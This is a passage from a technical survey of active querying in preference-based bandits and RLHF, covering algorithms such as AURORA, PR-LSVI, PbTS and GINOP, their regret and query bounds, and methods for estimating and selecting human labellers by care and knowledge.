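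The two rules waste questions in opposite situations. Suppose the estimated difference is 0.8 and could be wrong by 0.3. The sign is certain, so the learner of Dekel and colleagues doesn't ask. APPO, set for a gap of 0.2, still asks because the possible error is above its limit of 0.1. For an exact tie, the sign is always in doubt, so the learner of Dekel and colleagues asks in every round, while APPO's learner eventually stops. With two options, a learner can apply both tests and ask only if the sign is in doubt and the uncertainty is above the threshold. If it doesn't ask because the sign is clear, it picks the better option. If it doesn't ask because the uncertainty is low, the loss is below the gap, so the guarantee still holds.

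Other rules decide at random whether to ask. In *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022), the learner requests feedback with a probability that varies from round to round, and divides what it observes by that probability to correct for the rounds it skipped. As long as the probability never reaches zero, an early mistake can't become permanent the way it does under a fixed threshold.

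*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) extended the theory to more than two possible labels and to general classes of functions. It uses the eluder dimension, which measures how often a function's values can still be hard to predict from earlier observations. In the same year, Sekhari and colleagues brought such guarantees to dueling bandits with an algorithm called AURORA. According to Ji and colleagues, AURORA's gap-dependent regret bound contains the square of the number of options, which is a million for 1,000 drafts. APPO's main theoretical advance is removing that factor, although its bound counts the loss of only one option in each pair, while AURORA's counts the losses of both.

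### Selective sampling with several teachers

Dekel and colleagues also considered $m$ teachers with different areas of expertise, which the learner has to infer from their answers. Each teacher has a weight vector, and their confidence on an example is the absolute value of its inner product with that vector. A teacher whose vector is nearly perpendicular to the example answers almost at random, so the example lies outside their expertise. The experts on an example are the teachers whose confidence is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the highest, and the correct label is defined as the one their average favours. With $\tau = 0$ the learner tries to match the most confident teacher, and with $\tau = 1$ the average of all the teachers.

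The learner estimates every teacher's vector and then checks whether its predicted verdict is stable, meaning that adding or removing teachers on the borderline of expertise could neither reverse it nor bring the average too close to zero. If the verdict is unstable, one version of the algorithm queries all $m$ teachers, while the other queries only the apparent experts. The second version saves labels when few teachers know about a given topic, but the part of its bounds that covers estimation error is larger by a factor of $m$. Both query bounds also count the rounds in which the true verdict is itself unstable, because the learner may have to keep asking in those rounds.

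Dekel and colleagues tested the approach on search-engine data with simulated teachers, because they had trouble finding a large dataset labelled by several real ones. In the scenario with 100 teachers trained on separate topics, the best teacher was wrong 16% of the time on average and the worst 55%.

In this model, confidence measures how consistently a teacher answers, which depends more on care than on knowledge. Suppose nine teachers lean towards the right answer with confidence 0.3 each, and a tenth is firmly wrong with confidence 0.9. With $\tau = 0.2$, the tenth is the only expert, and the learner does well by the theorem's standard when it copies that teacher's mistake. With $\tau = 1$, the average over all ten teachers favours the right answer by 0.18. The model has no true reward vector apart from the teachers' own, so the learner cannot determine from their labels which value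 of $\tau$ to prefer.

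## Trading regret for fewer questions when the gap is unknown

The threshold in the previous section is safe only if the designer knows the smallest gap between the best draft and any worse one. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but a live learner never observes its loss, so a run doesn't reveal whether the threshold was too high. Checking each value also takes fresh labels, and the gap may be so close to zero that a low enough threshold would require too many of them. A designer who doesn't know the gap can instead accept a small loss per round and calculate how many questions that takes.

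### The frontier for linear rewards

A silent round costs at most $2\rho\Gamma$, as shown earlier, or $\rho\Gamma$ if there are only two drafts. To keep this loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$, the designer sets $\Gamma = \epsilon/(2\rho)$. The query cap from the previous section then becomes

$$n \le \frac{8d\rho^2\ln(1+n/d)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this is $d\rho^2/\epsilon^2$, so halving the tolerated loss takes about four times as many questions. The table uses $d = 10$ and two values for the radius. The first, $\rho = 4$, corresponds to about two standard deviations near a tie and has no proof. The second, between 37 and 40 in these rows, is the proven radius for $\delta = 0.05$ and score differences of at most 1.

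| Tolerated loss $\epsilon$ | Ten perpendicular directions, $\rho = 4$ | General cap, $\rho = 4$ | General cap, proven radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16,000 | 333,000 | 42 million |
| 0.1 | 64,000 | 1.5 million | 201 million |
| 0.05 | 256,000 | 6.9 million | 950 million |

The rounds with questions add at most $\epsilon$ times the cap to the regret, so the total regret is at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of $T$ and the cap, whatever the gaps are. As before, the rounds without questions add no regret if every gap is larger than $\epsilon$.

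A designer who can put a price $c$ on each question can choose $\epsilon$ to minimise the sum of the guaranteed loss and the labelling cost. With $C/\epsilon^2$ questions, this sum is $\epsilon T + cC/\epsilon^2$, which is smallest when the guaranteed loss $\epsilon T$ is twice the labelling cost. With $\rho = 4$ and perpendicular directions, $C$ is 640. At a price of 0.1 per question and a million rounds, the best $\epsilon$ is about 0.05, which takes about 250,000 questions. Over eight million rounds, the best $\epsilon$ is half as large and the total cost is four times as high, because the minimum total grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ji and colleagues report the same rate for Tucker and colleagues' bandits with costly observations.

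### Asking while several options could be best

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents AURORA, an algorithm that needs neither a gap nor a tolerance. The labeller's preference between two options is a number between −1 and 1, such as a difference in reward, and a response curve turns it into the probability that the labeller chooses one option over the other. The learner has a class of candidate preference functions that contains the true one, and every function in the class must rank the options without cycles.

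The learner also needs an online regression oracle, a procedure that predicts the preference for each queried pair before seeing the answer. Its total prediction loss may exceed that of the best function in the class by at most a known amount $\Upsilon$. For a finite class and the logistic curve, $\Upsilon$ can be the logarithm of the number of functions.

1. The learner keeps every function whose squared differences from the oracle's past predictions, summed over the queried pairs, are at most $\rho^2$.
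2. It lists the options that are best under at least one surviving function. If only one option is left, it delivers that option without asking.
3. Otherwise it computes the width, which is the largest disagreement between two surviving functions about any pair on the list. The width is an upper limit on the loss of every listed option, so the running total of widths serves as an estimate of regret.
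4. While this total is below $\sqrt{KT/\rho^2}$, the learner picks two options from the list uniformly at random and asks about them.
5. Once the total reaches that level, the learner favours options that look good. If rewards generate the preferences, an option whose estimated reward is $g$ below the best gets probability $1/(K + \gamma g)$, where $\gamma = \sqrt{KT/\rho^2}$, and the apparent best gets the rest.

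With three drafts and $\gamma = 100$, a draft that looks 0.2 worse than the best gets probability 0.04, and one that looks 0.8 worse gets 0.01.

The three reward vectors from the earlier update by hand show when the questions stop (ignoring the limit of 1 on differences). While (2, 4) remains possible, either A or B could be best, so the learner asks. Once the answers have ruled it out, A is best under both (4, 2) and (6, 1), though by different amounts, so the learner has no further question for this user. It may ask again for a later user, if the best draft under one vector is not the best under the other.

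With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{KT\rho^2},\; \frac{K^2\rho^4 d_E}{\Delta}\right\}\right), \qquad \text{queries} = \tilde O\left(\min\left\{T,\; \frac{K^3\rho^6 d_E^2}{\Delta^2}\right\}\right),$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension. (The paper writes $A$ for $K$ and $\beta$ for $\rho^2$.) Regret here counts the losses of both options. The learner gets the smaller bound in each pair without knowing $\Delta$, although it has to know $T$ to decide when to switch sampling rules.

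### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension of a function class measures how many pairs in a row can each have a value that is hard to predict from the values on earlier pairs. A pair depends on a set of earlier pairs, at accuracy $\epsilon$, if any two functions in the class whose squared differences on the earlier pairs sum to at most $\epsilon^2$ also differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the new pair. The eluder dimension at accuracy $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some accuracy $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$, no pair depends on its predecessors.

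Suppose the preference is $\theta z$, where the unknown weight $\theta$ lies in an interval of length 1 and the feature difference $z$ is between 0 and 1. At accuracy 0.1 the eluder dimension is 8. Each new comparison that counts towards the dimension must have a $z^2$ larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, so the sum at least doubles each time. Since $z^2$ is at most 1, the sequence soon ends. With $d$ weights the dimension is about $d$, up to logarithms. A class that allows 1,000 pairs to have unrelated preferences has dimension 1,000, because answers about 999 of them reveal nothing about the last.

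The dimension limits the number of questions in the same way as the elliptical potential lemma. Suppose two surviving functions differ by more than $\epsilon$ on the pair in question. Every separate group of earlier queries on which this pair depends must then contribute more than $\epsilon^2$ to their squared differences. Two survivors are both close to the oracle's predictions, so their squared differences sum to at most $4\rho^2$, and there can be at most $4\rho^2/\epsilon^2$ such groups. But among many queries with a large disagreement, at least one must depend on many separate groups, because no group can stay independent for longer than $d_E$ queries. The number of queries on which the survivors disagree by more than $\epsilon$ is therefore at most

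$$\left(\frac{4\rho^2}{\epsilon^2} + 1\right)d_E.$$

If a second option is still on the list, it scores at least as high as the true best option under some surviving function, but lower by at least the gap $\Delta$ under the true function. The width is therefore at least $\Delta$, which can't happen often.

### What the switch costs

The published query bound is much larger than this argument suggests, for two reasons. First, the learner asks about a random pair, while the width is measured on the pair with the greatest disagreement. A uniform draw picks that pair with probability at least $1/K^2$, which contributes a factor of $K^2$. Second, the proof limits the number of questions only if the switch in step 5 never happens. If the switch might happen, the proof counts every round as a question.

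For a class of 1,000 functions with the logistic curve, $\delta = 0.05$ and $T$ equal to one billion rounds, the paper's formula gives a $\rho^2$ of about 4,100. With ten options, the worst-case regret bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 900 million rounds. If $d_E$ is 10 and the gap is 0.2, the query bound falls below $T$ only after about $10^{22}$ rounds. Sekhari and colleagues leave practical implementations to future work, so these constants are the only numbers available.

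Their lemmas also support a simpler rule that always asks about the pair on the list with the greatest disagreement and never switches. The width on each queried pair is then at least $\Delta$, so the learner asks at most $(4\rho^2/\Delta^2 + 1)d_E$ questions, or about 4 million in the example, without needing to know the gap. Its worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{\rho^2 d_E T}$, which is worse than AURORA's when the eluder dimension is much larger than the number of options. That could easily be the case for ten drafts and a class of neural networks, which would make switching worthwhile.

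Near-ties cause trouble for both rules. If two drafts are exactly equal, some survivors will always prefer each of them, and the learner never stops asking. Sekhari and colleagues adapt their bounds to this case by adding a term in $T_\epsilon$, the number of rounds whose gap is at most $\epsilon$. The term is $T_\epsilon\rho^2$ in the regret bound and $T_\epsilon^2\rho^2/K$ in the query bound. If 1% of a million rounds are near-ties, $T_\epsilon^2$ is 100 million and the query bound is useless. A tolerance works better. The learner doesn't ask when the width is at most $\epsilon$, which adds at most $\epsilon$ of regret per round for each option, and under the simpler rule the cap on questions becomes $(4\rho^2/\epsilon^2 + 1)d_E$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is about 16 million questions in the example, even if every round is a near-tie.

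If preferences are assumed to lie between −1 and 1, then under the standard logistic curve no draft can beat another more than 73% of the time, although people reject a terrible answer far more often than that. A designer can stretch the curve to allow for this, but this lowers its smallest slope $\kappa$, and $\rho^2$ grows like $1/\kappa^2$.

### Imitation learning

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to tasks with $H$ steps by running one copy of AURORA per step. The labeller compares two actions by how well the task would go if the labeller's own policy were followed afterwards. The learner carries out one of the two actions at random. Its regret, measured against the labeller's policy, is at most $H$ times the bandit bound, minus a term that is never negative. The query bound is also $H$ times the bandit one.

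The subtracted term means that the learner can outperform its labeller. Suppose a support agent usually answers at once, which is worth 0.6, but asking a clarifying question first and then continuing as usual would be worth 0.8. If the agent recognises this when comparing the two, the learner learns to ask first. DAgger, a standard method that copies an expert's actions, has no such guarantee. However, the result requires labellers to judge the long-run effects of their own behaviour correctly. The learner also improves on that behaviour one step at a time, which may not lead to the best policy.

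### Asking when random draws disagree

A learner must search all surviving functions to list every option that could be best, which is impractical for large function classes. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces this search with random draws. Its first algorithm, PR-LSVI, compares trajectories in environments where both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

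In each episode the learner fits a reward vector to the answers and adds normal noise with covariance $s^2V_n^{-1}$, so the noise is largest in directions that the queries haven't covered. It also adds noise to its estimates of future value, computes the best policy for this noisy model, and runs that policy alongside the one from the previous episode. Ordinary planning methods work here because the noisy reward vector assigns a reward to every step, whereas an optimism bonus for a whole trajectory can't easily be divided among its steps.

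The learner queries the labeller only if two reward vectors drawn from its noise distribution would differ by more than $\epsilon$ on average in the difference in reward they give between the two trajectories. For normal noise, this disagreement is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s\,u(z)$, so its expected size is $1.13\,s\,u(z)$. The learner can therefore check the condition without drawing any vectors, by comparing the uncertainty $u(z)$ with the threshold $\Gamma = 0.89\,\epsilon/s$.

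Let $G = 1/\kappa + S^2$, where $S$ bounds the length of $\theta$. (Wu and Sun use $\kappa$ for the reciprocal of the slope.) With high probability,

$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\left(\epsilon T\sqrt d + d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt{GT} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}G^{3/2}\right), \qquad \text{queries} = \tilde O\left(\frac{d^4G^2}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The term $\epsilon T\sqrt d$ comes from the rounds in which the algorithm does not query the labeller. The argument is similar to the one for such rounds in the linear bandit. When the noisy model is optimistic, which happens with at least a constant probability, the new policy's loss is at most the error in its predicted advantage over the previous policy. In a round without a query, the part of this error due to rewards is small.

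If $\epsilon$ is $T^{-b}$ for some $b$ up to 1/2, regret over $T$ episodes grows like $T^{1-b}$ and the number of questions like $T^{2b}$. Ignoring all other factors, over a million episodes $b = 1/4$ gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 questions, while $b = 1/2$ lowers regret to 1,000 but uses a question in every episode. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that these exponents can't be improved.

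The other factors are large. With $d = H = 10$, $S = 1$ and total rewards between 0 and 1, the last term of the regret bound is about $10^{15}$, although two policies together can lose at most 2 per episode. The query bound is larger than it needs to be. The noise scale $s$ has order $\sqrt{dG}$, so applying the elliptical potential lemma to the equivalent threshold gives a count of order $d^2G/\epsilon^2$, which is about 600 times smaller in this example.

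Wu and Sun suggest comparing a trajectory from the current policy with one from an older policy, which keeps the pair informative for longer. Christiano and colleagues compared two trajectories from the same policy, which become more alike as the policy converges.

### The Bayesian version

Wu and Sun's second algorithm, PbTS, works for general classes and draws one model per episode from a posterior instead of adding noise. It compares that model's best policy with the previous one, as Feng and Fu's learner does. It queries the labeller when two independent posterior draws would disagree about the reward difference by more than $\epsilon$ on average.

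In the update by hand, the three reward vectors put the difference between A and B at 0.2, 0.9 and −0.8. Two draws disagree by 0.76 on average before any answer, by 0.66 after one answer in favour of A, and by 0.54 after a second, when a learner with a threshold of 0.6 would stop. If a learner continued and ruled out (2, 4), two draws from the remaining vectors would still disagree by about 0.33 on average. With a threshold of 0.2 it would keep asking even though both vectors favour A, whereas AURORA would stop.

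Let $\mathcal N_P$ and $\mathcal N_R$ measure the sizes of the classes of transition models and reward differences. The bounds, averaged over the prior, are

$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\left(\epsilon T + H^2 d_P\sqrt{T\ln\mathcal N_P} + \frac{d_1}{\kappa}\sqrt{T\ln\mathcal N_R}\right),$$

$$\text{queries} = \tilde O\left(\min\left\{\frac{d_1\sqrt{T\ln\mathcal N_R}}{\kappa\epsilon},\; \frac{d_2\ln\mathcal N_R}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2}\right\}\right).$$

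Here $d_2$ is the eluder dimension of the reward differences defined above, and $d_1$ is the version that sums absolute differences instead of squares, which is never larger than $d_2$. The dimension $d_P$ is defined like $d_1$, but for the transition models. The query bound with $d_1$ helps only if $d_1$ is much smaller than $d_2$. If they are equal, this bound exceeds $T$ whenever it is the smaller of the two query bounds.

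### Choosing between the rules

| Rule | What the designer must supply | Main computation | Response to low care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, linear rewards | Tolerance, $\kappa$, bound on $\theta$ | One matrix calculation per draft | Asks no more, errs more |
| AURORA (Sekhari and colleagues) | $T$, $\kappa$, function class, oracle's error bound | Search over all surviving functions | Keeps asking |
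| PR-LSVI (Wu and Sun) | Tolerance, $\kappa$, bound on $\theta$, features | Fitting and planning in polynomial time | Asks no more, errs more |
| PbTS (Wu and Sun) | Tolerance, prior, response curve | Draws from the posterior | Asks more if it knows the care |

None of the four requires the gap as an input, but three require a tolerance instead. A designer can usually say how much loss is acceptable, whereas the gap depends on all future users and drafts.

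The rules differ most when the labeller is careless. Like the fixed threshold, PR-LSVI stops asking on schedule even if the answers are random. AURORA estimates the labeller's preferences on the scale of the answers, where a gap of $\Delta$ shrinks to $\beta\Delta$, so several options stay on its list for longer. Under the simpler rule, the question cap grows like $1/\beta^2$, from 4 million to about 400 million when $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.1. If the labeller answers at random, AURORA never stops asking. This wastes labels, but it lets the designer see that something is wrong, which stopping on schedule would not.

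PbTS lies in between. If the true $\beta$ is 0.1 and the learner uses that value, each answer shifts the posterior only slightly, so the learner makes more queries. If it uses $\beta = 1$ instead, its estimate of $\theta$ is really an estimate of $0.1\,\theta$. It stops at about the usual time, and a tolerance of 0.1 then allows a real loss of about 1. None of these rules detects a labeller with limited knowledge.

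### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused more on which pair to ask about than on whether to ask. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that existing optimistic methods can choose comparisons that miss the most important uncertainty, and that those methods' regret can then grow linearly over exponentially long horizons. Their scheme asks about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy, with regret polynomial in all the model's parameters. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines informative questions with lazy updates, which reduce the labellers' workload. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, but its aim is an accurate reward model, so it doesn't address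 regret during learning.

*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) constructs problems with numerical rewards in which no algorithm can achieve both the optimal number of queries and sublinear regret. In these problems the most informative options are also bad ones, so learning quickly increases regret.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, replace the eluder dimension, citing a 2025 proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that, for generalised linear models, any such dimension defined over the whole class must grow with $1/\kappa$. Their replacement accounts for the slope of the response curve near the true function, so $1/\kappa$ appears only in a lower-order term of the regret bound. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the two options that maximise the sum of their estimated rewards plus the surviving functions' largest disagreement about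 the difference in reward between them.

GINOP asks in every round, but a designer could easily add a threshold. Let $\omega$ be the disagreement about the chosen pair $(x, x')$, and let $\hat f$ be the estimated reward. This pair has the highest score, so it scores at least as well as the pair formed by the best option and $x$. If the true function has not been eliminated, this means the loss of $x$ is at most $\hat f(x') - \hat f(x) + \omega$. By the same argument, the loss of $x'$ is at most $\hat f(x) - \hat f(x') + \omega$. Adding the two bounds cancels the estimates, so the average of the two losses is at most $\omega$. A learner that asks only when $\omega > \epsilon$ therefore has an average loss of at most $\epsilon$ in the rounds where it doesn't ask, with no assumption about the gap.

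## Estimating labeller quality and coping with wrong labels

A threshold for asking is safe only if the designer knows roughly how careful the labellers are, and the Bayesian procedures need values for both care and knowledgeability. Ordinary answers don't reveal either number, but a designer can estimate both by repeating some questions and including others with known answers. The same checks expose several kinds of wrong label that the labeller model leaves out.

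### What ordinary answers can't reveal

With $z_n$ as the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, the probability of $N$ answers satisfies

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma(\beta\,\vartheta\cdot z_n) = \prod_{n=1}^{N}\sigma\left((c\beta)\,\tfrac{\vartheta}{c}\cdot z_n\right) \quad\text{for every } c \ne 0.$$

The answers therefore depend only on the product $\beta\vartheta$, so the designer has to fix the scale of the rewards before estimating $\beta$, for example by giving $\vartheta$ length 1 or by using a pair with a known reward gap. The product is also unchanged when $c$ is negative, so the answers cannot distinguish a labeller who reverses every answer from an honest labeller with the opposite tastes.

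A prior on $\vartheta$ fixes the scale only loosely. If the coordinates of $\vartheta$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and a known standard deviation, the length of $\vartheta$ is still random, so even if $\beta\vartheta$ were known exactly, $\beta$ would be known only to within about 36% when $d = 4$, or 23% when $d = 10$.

Knowledgeability is harder to estimate. The answers depend on $\theta$ only through $\vartheta$, and under a flat prior on $\theta$

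$$\int \mathcal N\left(\vartheta;\,\theta,\,I/\lambda^2\right)d\theta = 1 \quad\text{for every } \lambda.$$

Averaging over $\theta$ thus removes $\lambda$ from the likelihood, however many answers one labeller gives. If the prior on each weight is instead normal with standard deviation 1, each coordinate of $\vartheta$ has variance $1 + 1/\lambda^2$. This variance is 1.01 for $\lambda = 10$ and 1 for a perfect labeller, a difference too small to detect from a handful of weights.

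If $\theta$ is known from another source, $\lambda$ is easier to estimate than Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) conclude. They call it "not quite 'estimable'" because one environment provides only one pair of $\theta$ and $\vartheta$. But in their model each of the $d$ weights has its own independent error, so one labeller gives an estimate of $1/\lambda^2$ with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 45% when $d = 10$. With $m$ labellers, the relative standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

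If $\theta$ is unknown, the designer can compare labellers with each other, because the spread of their $\vartheta$'s also depends on $\lambda$. This comparison misses any error they share. For example, if $\lambda$ is 10 and a fifth of the error variance is common to everyone, the estimate from the spread would be about 11. Questions with known answers can correct this estimate, but adding more labellers doesn't.

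### Measuring care and knowledge

Repeated questions measure care. If a labeller picks their favourite of a pair with probability $p$, two independent answers agree with probability $g = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so

$$p = \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt{2g - 1}\right).$$

Suppose a labeller sees 100 pairs twice and gives the same answer 82 times. Then $p$ is 0.9, and for a typical pair $\beta$ times the judged difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.8.

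To measure knowledge as well, the designer can proceed as follows.

1. Collect reference pairs whose better option is known independently, for instance because someone has checked the facts in both drafts.
2. Hide them among ordinary pairs and show each one twice to the same labeller, far apart and with the positions swapped. Otherwise a labeller who remembers the earlier answer will seem more careful than they are.
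3. Record how often the answers are right and how often a labeller agrees with themselves.
4. Find the values of $\beta\Delta$ and $\lambda\Delta/|z|$ that reproduce both rates.

For step 4, let $v = \beta\,\vartheta\cdot z$. Across labellers, $v$ is normally distributed with mean $\beta\Delta$ and standard deviation $\beta|z|/\lambda$. The expected accuracy is $E[\sigma(v)]$, and the expected self-agreement is $1 - 2E[\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))]$. The table shows three groups of labellers judging a pair with $\Delta = 0.1$ and $|z| = 1$.

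| Care $\beta$ | Knowledgeability $\lambda$ | Answers that are right | Agreement with self | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | infinite | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 10 | 70% | 64% | 58% |
| infinite | 5.2 | 70% | 100% | 58% |

All three groups are equally accurate, but they need different remedies. If the labellers know $\theta$ but are careless, the learner can collect more answers from anyone. Perfectly careful labellers who don't know $\theta$ will never change their answers, so the learner has to recruit other people. Agreement between people is the same in every group, so the learner can't use it to tell carelessness from ignorance.

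A few repeated questions are enough to tell the extreme cases apart, but distinguishing a self-agreement of 64% from one of 58% takes about 420 labellers, each answering the pair twice, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The designer also needs to know the reference pair's gap to calculate $\beta$ and $\lambda$ from the two products, although most of the error-rate formulas use only the products.

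Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) estimate a labeller's care, $\beta$, in a similar way in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. If a labeller prefers the worse option with probability $P$, then $\ln(1/P - 1)$ equals $\beta\Delta$. Using the same pair for every labeller puts all the estimates on one scale, even if the gap $\Delta$ is unknown. They simulated two labellers, with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, rescaled the larger estimate to 1, and judged the method accurate because the mean squared error was 0.061. But that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25. Since the rescaling fixes the larger value, the error must come mostly from the labeller whose true value is 0.01. The simulation therefore shows that the method can rank labellers, but doesn't establish that it can measure a careless labeller's $\beta$ accurately.

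The scale also seems to have caused a mistake in their case study on vaccine trials, which treats three kinds of COVID-19 test as labellers with care values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. These appear to be values of $\beta\Delta$, because they give plausible accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% when the difference in value is 1. But the best and worst symptoms in the study differ by 7.5, so the simulated symptom survey ranks that pair correctly 94% of the time, and the antigen test gets it wrong only about once in 20,000 comparisons.

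### What published agreement rates imply

Freedman and colleagues cite three human-feedback studies from 2020 to 2022 in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If everyone judges by the same $\vartheta$ and all pairs have the same gap, the formula for $p$ turns these rates into values of $\beta\Delta$.

| Agreement | $p$ | $\beta\Delta$ if all gaps are equal | Spread of $\beta\Delta$ if gaps vary | Share of pairs with $\beta\Delta$ below 0.2 |
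|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 77% | 0.87 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5% |

The last two columns assume that the signed differences are normally distributed around zero, with the spread as the standard deviation. This is more realistic, because some pairs are near-ties and others are obvious. At a $\beta\Delta$ of 0.2 or less, the sequential test needs at least 133 answers on average to settle a pair. If a project's agreement is in this range, 5 to 12% of its pairs should therefore need that many answers to settle by repetition alone.

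If annotators weigh criteria differently, some of their disagreement reflects those differences rather than mistakes. Each person is then more consistent than one would infer from the table, and asking the same person again helps less. The rates are also old, and differences between current models' answers may be harder to judge, so a designer should measure agreement on their own pairs before relying on these rates.

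### The estimators used with stored comparisons

Agnihotri and colleagues mention two ways to estimate a labeller's care, $\beta$, from stored data in both of their papers, and they test the two estimates with warmPref-PS in the 2024 paper. Maximum likelihood picks the $\beta$ that makes the stored answers most probable. The other estimate is $c/\mathcal H$, where $c$ is a constant the designer chooses and $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the options in the stored data, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

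They estimate $\beta$ separately because adding it to the loss for $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ would make the loss non-convex. A more serious problem is that the joint loss has no minimum when the prior is centred on zero and the learner has only comparisons. Doubling $\beta$ while halving $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ keeps the fit to the answers the same and shrinks the penalty terms, so the learner can always lower the loss by repeating this step. To avoid this, the learner has to fix the length of $\vartheta$, or average over $\vartheta$ before choosing $\beta$.

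The entropy estimate makes sense for demonstrations, where a perfect expert always picks the best option and the entropy is zero, but it hardly works for random pairs. With ten options and independent draws, the winners have an entropy of 2.30 if the labeller chooses at random and 2.11 if the labeller is perfect. The estimated care therefore rises by only 9% as the true care goes from zero to infinity. With 20 stored comparisons, chance alone shifts the entropy by about 0.1. If the estimate counts both options in each pair, care has no effect on it. Either way, the result depends almost entirely on $c$.

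In their test, Agnihotri and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 to isolate the effect of care. Estimating $\beta$ raised regret compared with knowing it, but warmPref-PS with either estimator still did better than posterior sampling without stored data. This suggests that the algorithm tolerates a poor estimate of $\beta$ in small problems, but it doesn't show that the estimates were good.

Both papers also test the learner with deliberately wrong parameter values. The true $\lambda$ was 1,000 in one test and the true $\beta$ was 10 in another, and the learner assumed a different value each time. Regret increased with the size of the error, but the methods still outperformed their baselines on average over five runs.

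The tests with a wrong $\lambda$ don't cover the more dangerous mistake, taking a weak labeller for an expert, because the true $\lambda$ was 1,000 in all of them. If the learner knew $\vartheta$ exactly, the labeller's opinion about a weight would count as much as $\lambda^2$ live scores, given noise with standard deviation 1 and feature vectors of length 1. That is 100 scores for $\lambda = 10$ and a million for $\lambda = 1{,}000$. A learner that underestimates an expert wastes information, but live scores can replace it. A learner that takes a labeller with $\lambda = 10$ for one with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ needs about a million scores to halve an error that the labeller has introduced, and the default experiments with warmPref-PS lasted only 100 rounds.

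A wrong value of $\beta$ can do more damage in warmPref-PS, where the scores fix the scale of the rewards, than in PSPL, which has no scores. In PSPL, the answers determine the product $\beta\vartheta$, so a wrong $\beta$ mostly rescales the estimated rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

A further test replaced the Bradley-Terry labeller with one who always picks the option they rate higher. Both methods still beat their baselines. This labeller is a Bradley-Terry labeller who is infinitely careful, so the test amounts to trying another wrong value of $\beta$. It gives little evidence about how the methods perform with labellers who depart from the model in other ways.

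### Choosing whom to ask

When labellers differ, pooling their answers can distort the learned rewards. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single Bradley-Terry labeller can represent a mixture of different ones. Suppose half the answers come from a labeller with $\beta = 1$ and half from one with $\beta = 10$, and both know $\theta$. The pooled answers look like those of one labeller with $\beta = 4.6$ at a reward gap of 0.2, but with $\beta = 1.9$ at a gap of 1. A learner that records who gave each answer avoids this problem and can choose whom to ask next.

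In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, the learner receives a random pair and asks the labeller whose answer would, on average, leave the learner's beliefs most accurate. The method assumes that every labeller knows $\theta$ and that the learner is given each $\beta$. In a simulation with three reward weights and 21 labellers with care between 0 and 4, it learned the weights more accurately over 100 questions than always asking the most careful labeller or choosing one at random. It mostly chose careful labellers at first, then less careful ones once it had learned which option was better, because their mistakes helped it estimate by how much.

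The size of a difference in value matters only if a decision depends on it. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a system recommends conferences to a student. Benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student, theory papers 1, and application papers an unknown amount. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers. The first is better only if application papers are worth more than 6.3, so knowing that they are worth more than benchmark papers isn't enough to choose between the conferences.

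Active Teacher Selection treats labeller selection as a planning problem called a hidden utility bandit. At each step the learner either picks an option, whose value it never sees, or pays a labeller of its choice to compare a random pair. The learner simulates possible futures under its current beliefs and takes the step with the best expected result. As the number of simulations grows, its choice approaches the best one for those beliefs. The method has no finite-time bound on regret.

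The paper gives bounds on the number of questions, but they fail simple checks. If the learner needs $r$ correct answers, each answer is right with probability $p$, and the required confidence is $q$, the upper bound is $r(1-p)/(pq)$. For $r = 100$, $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.95$ this is 86, fewer than the 100 correct answers needed. The true number is about 200. The upper bound also falls as the required confidence rises. The lower bound, for ten items and the same $p$ and $q$, is negative.

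In simulations of the conference problem, Active Teacher Selection earned more than learners that asked on a fixed schedule, and choosing the labeller was much better than getting one at random. The three labellers had care 0, 0.01 and 50. The fixed-schedule learners could ask only the one with care 0.01, who is right about 52% of the time even on the easiest pair in the paper's example. Their poor results are therefore partly due to this labeller rather than the schedule.

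Liu, Shi and Sun choose the pair and the labeller together in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Within a budget of $T$ questions, their learner looks for the combinations that maximise the determinant of the total Fisher information,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\beta_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top,$$

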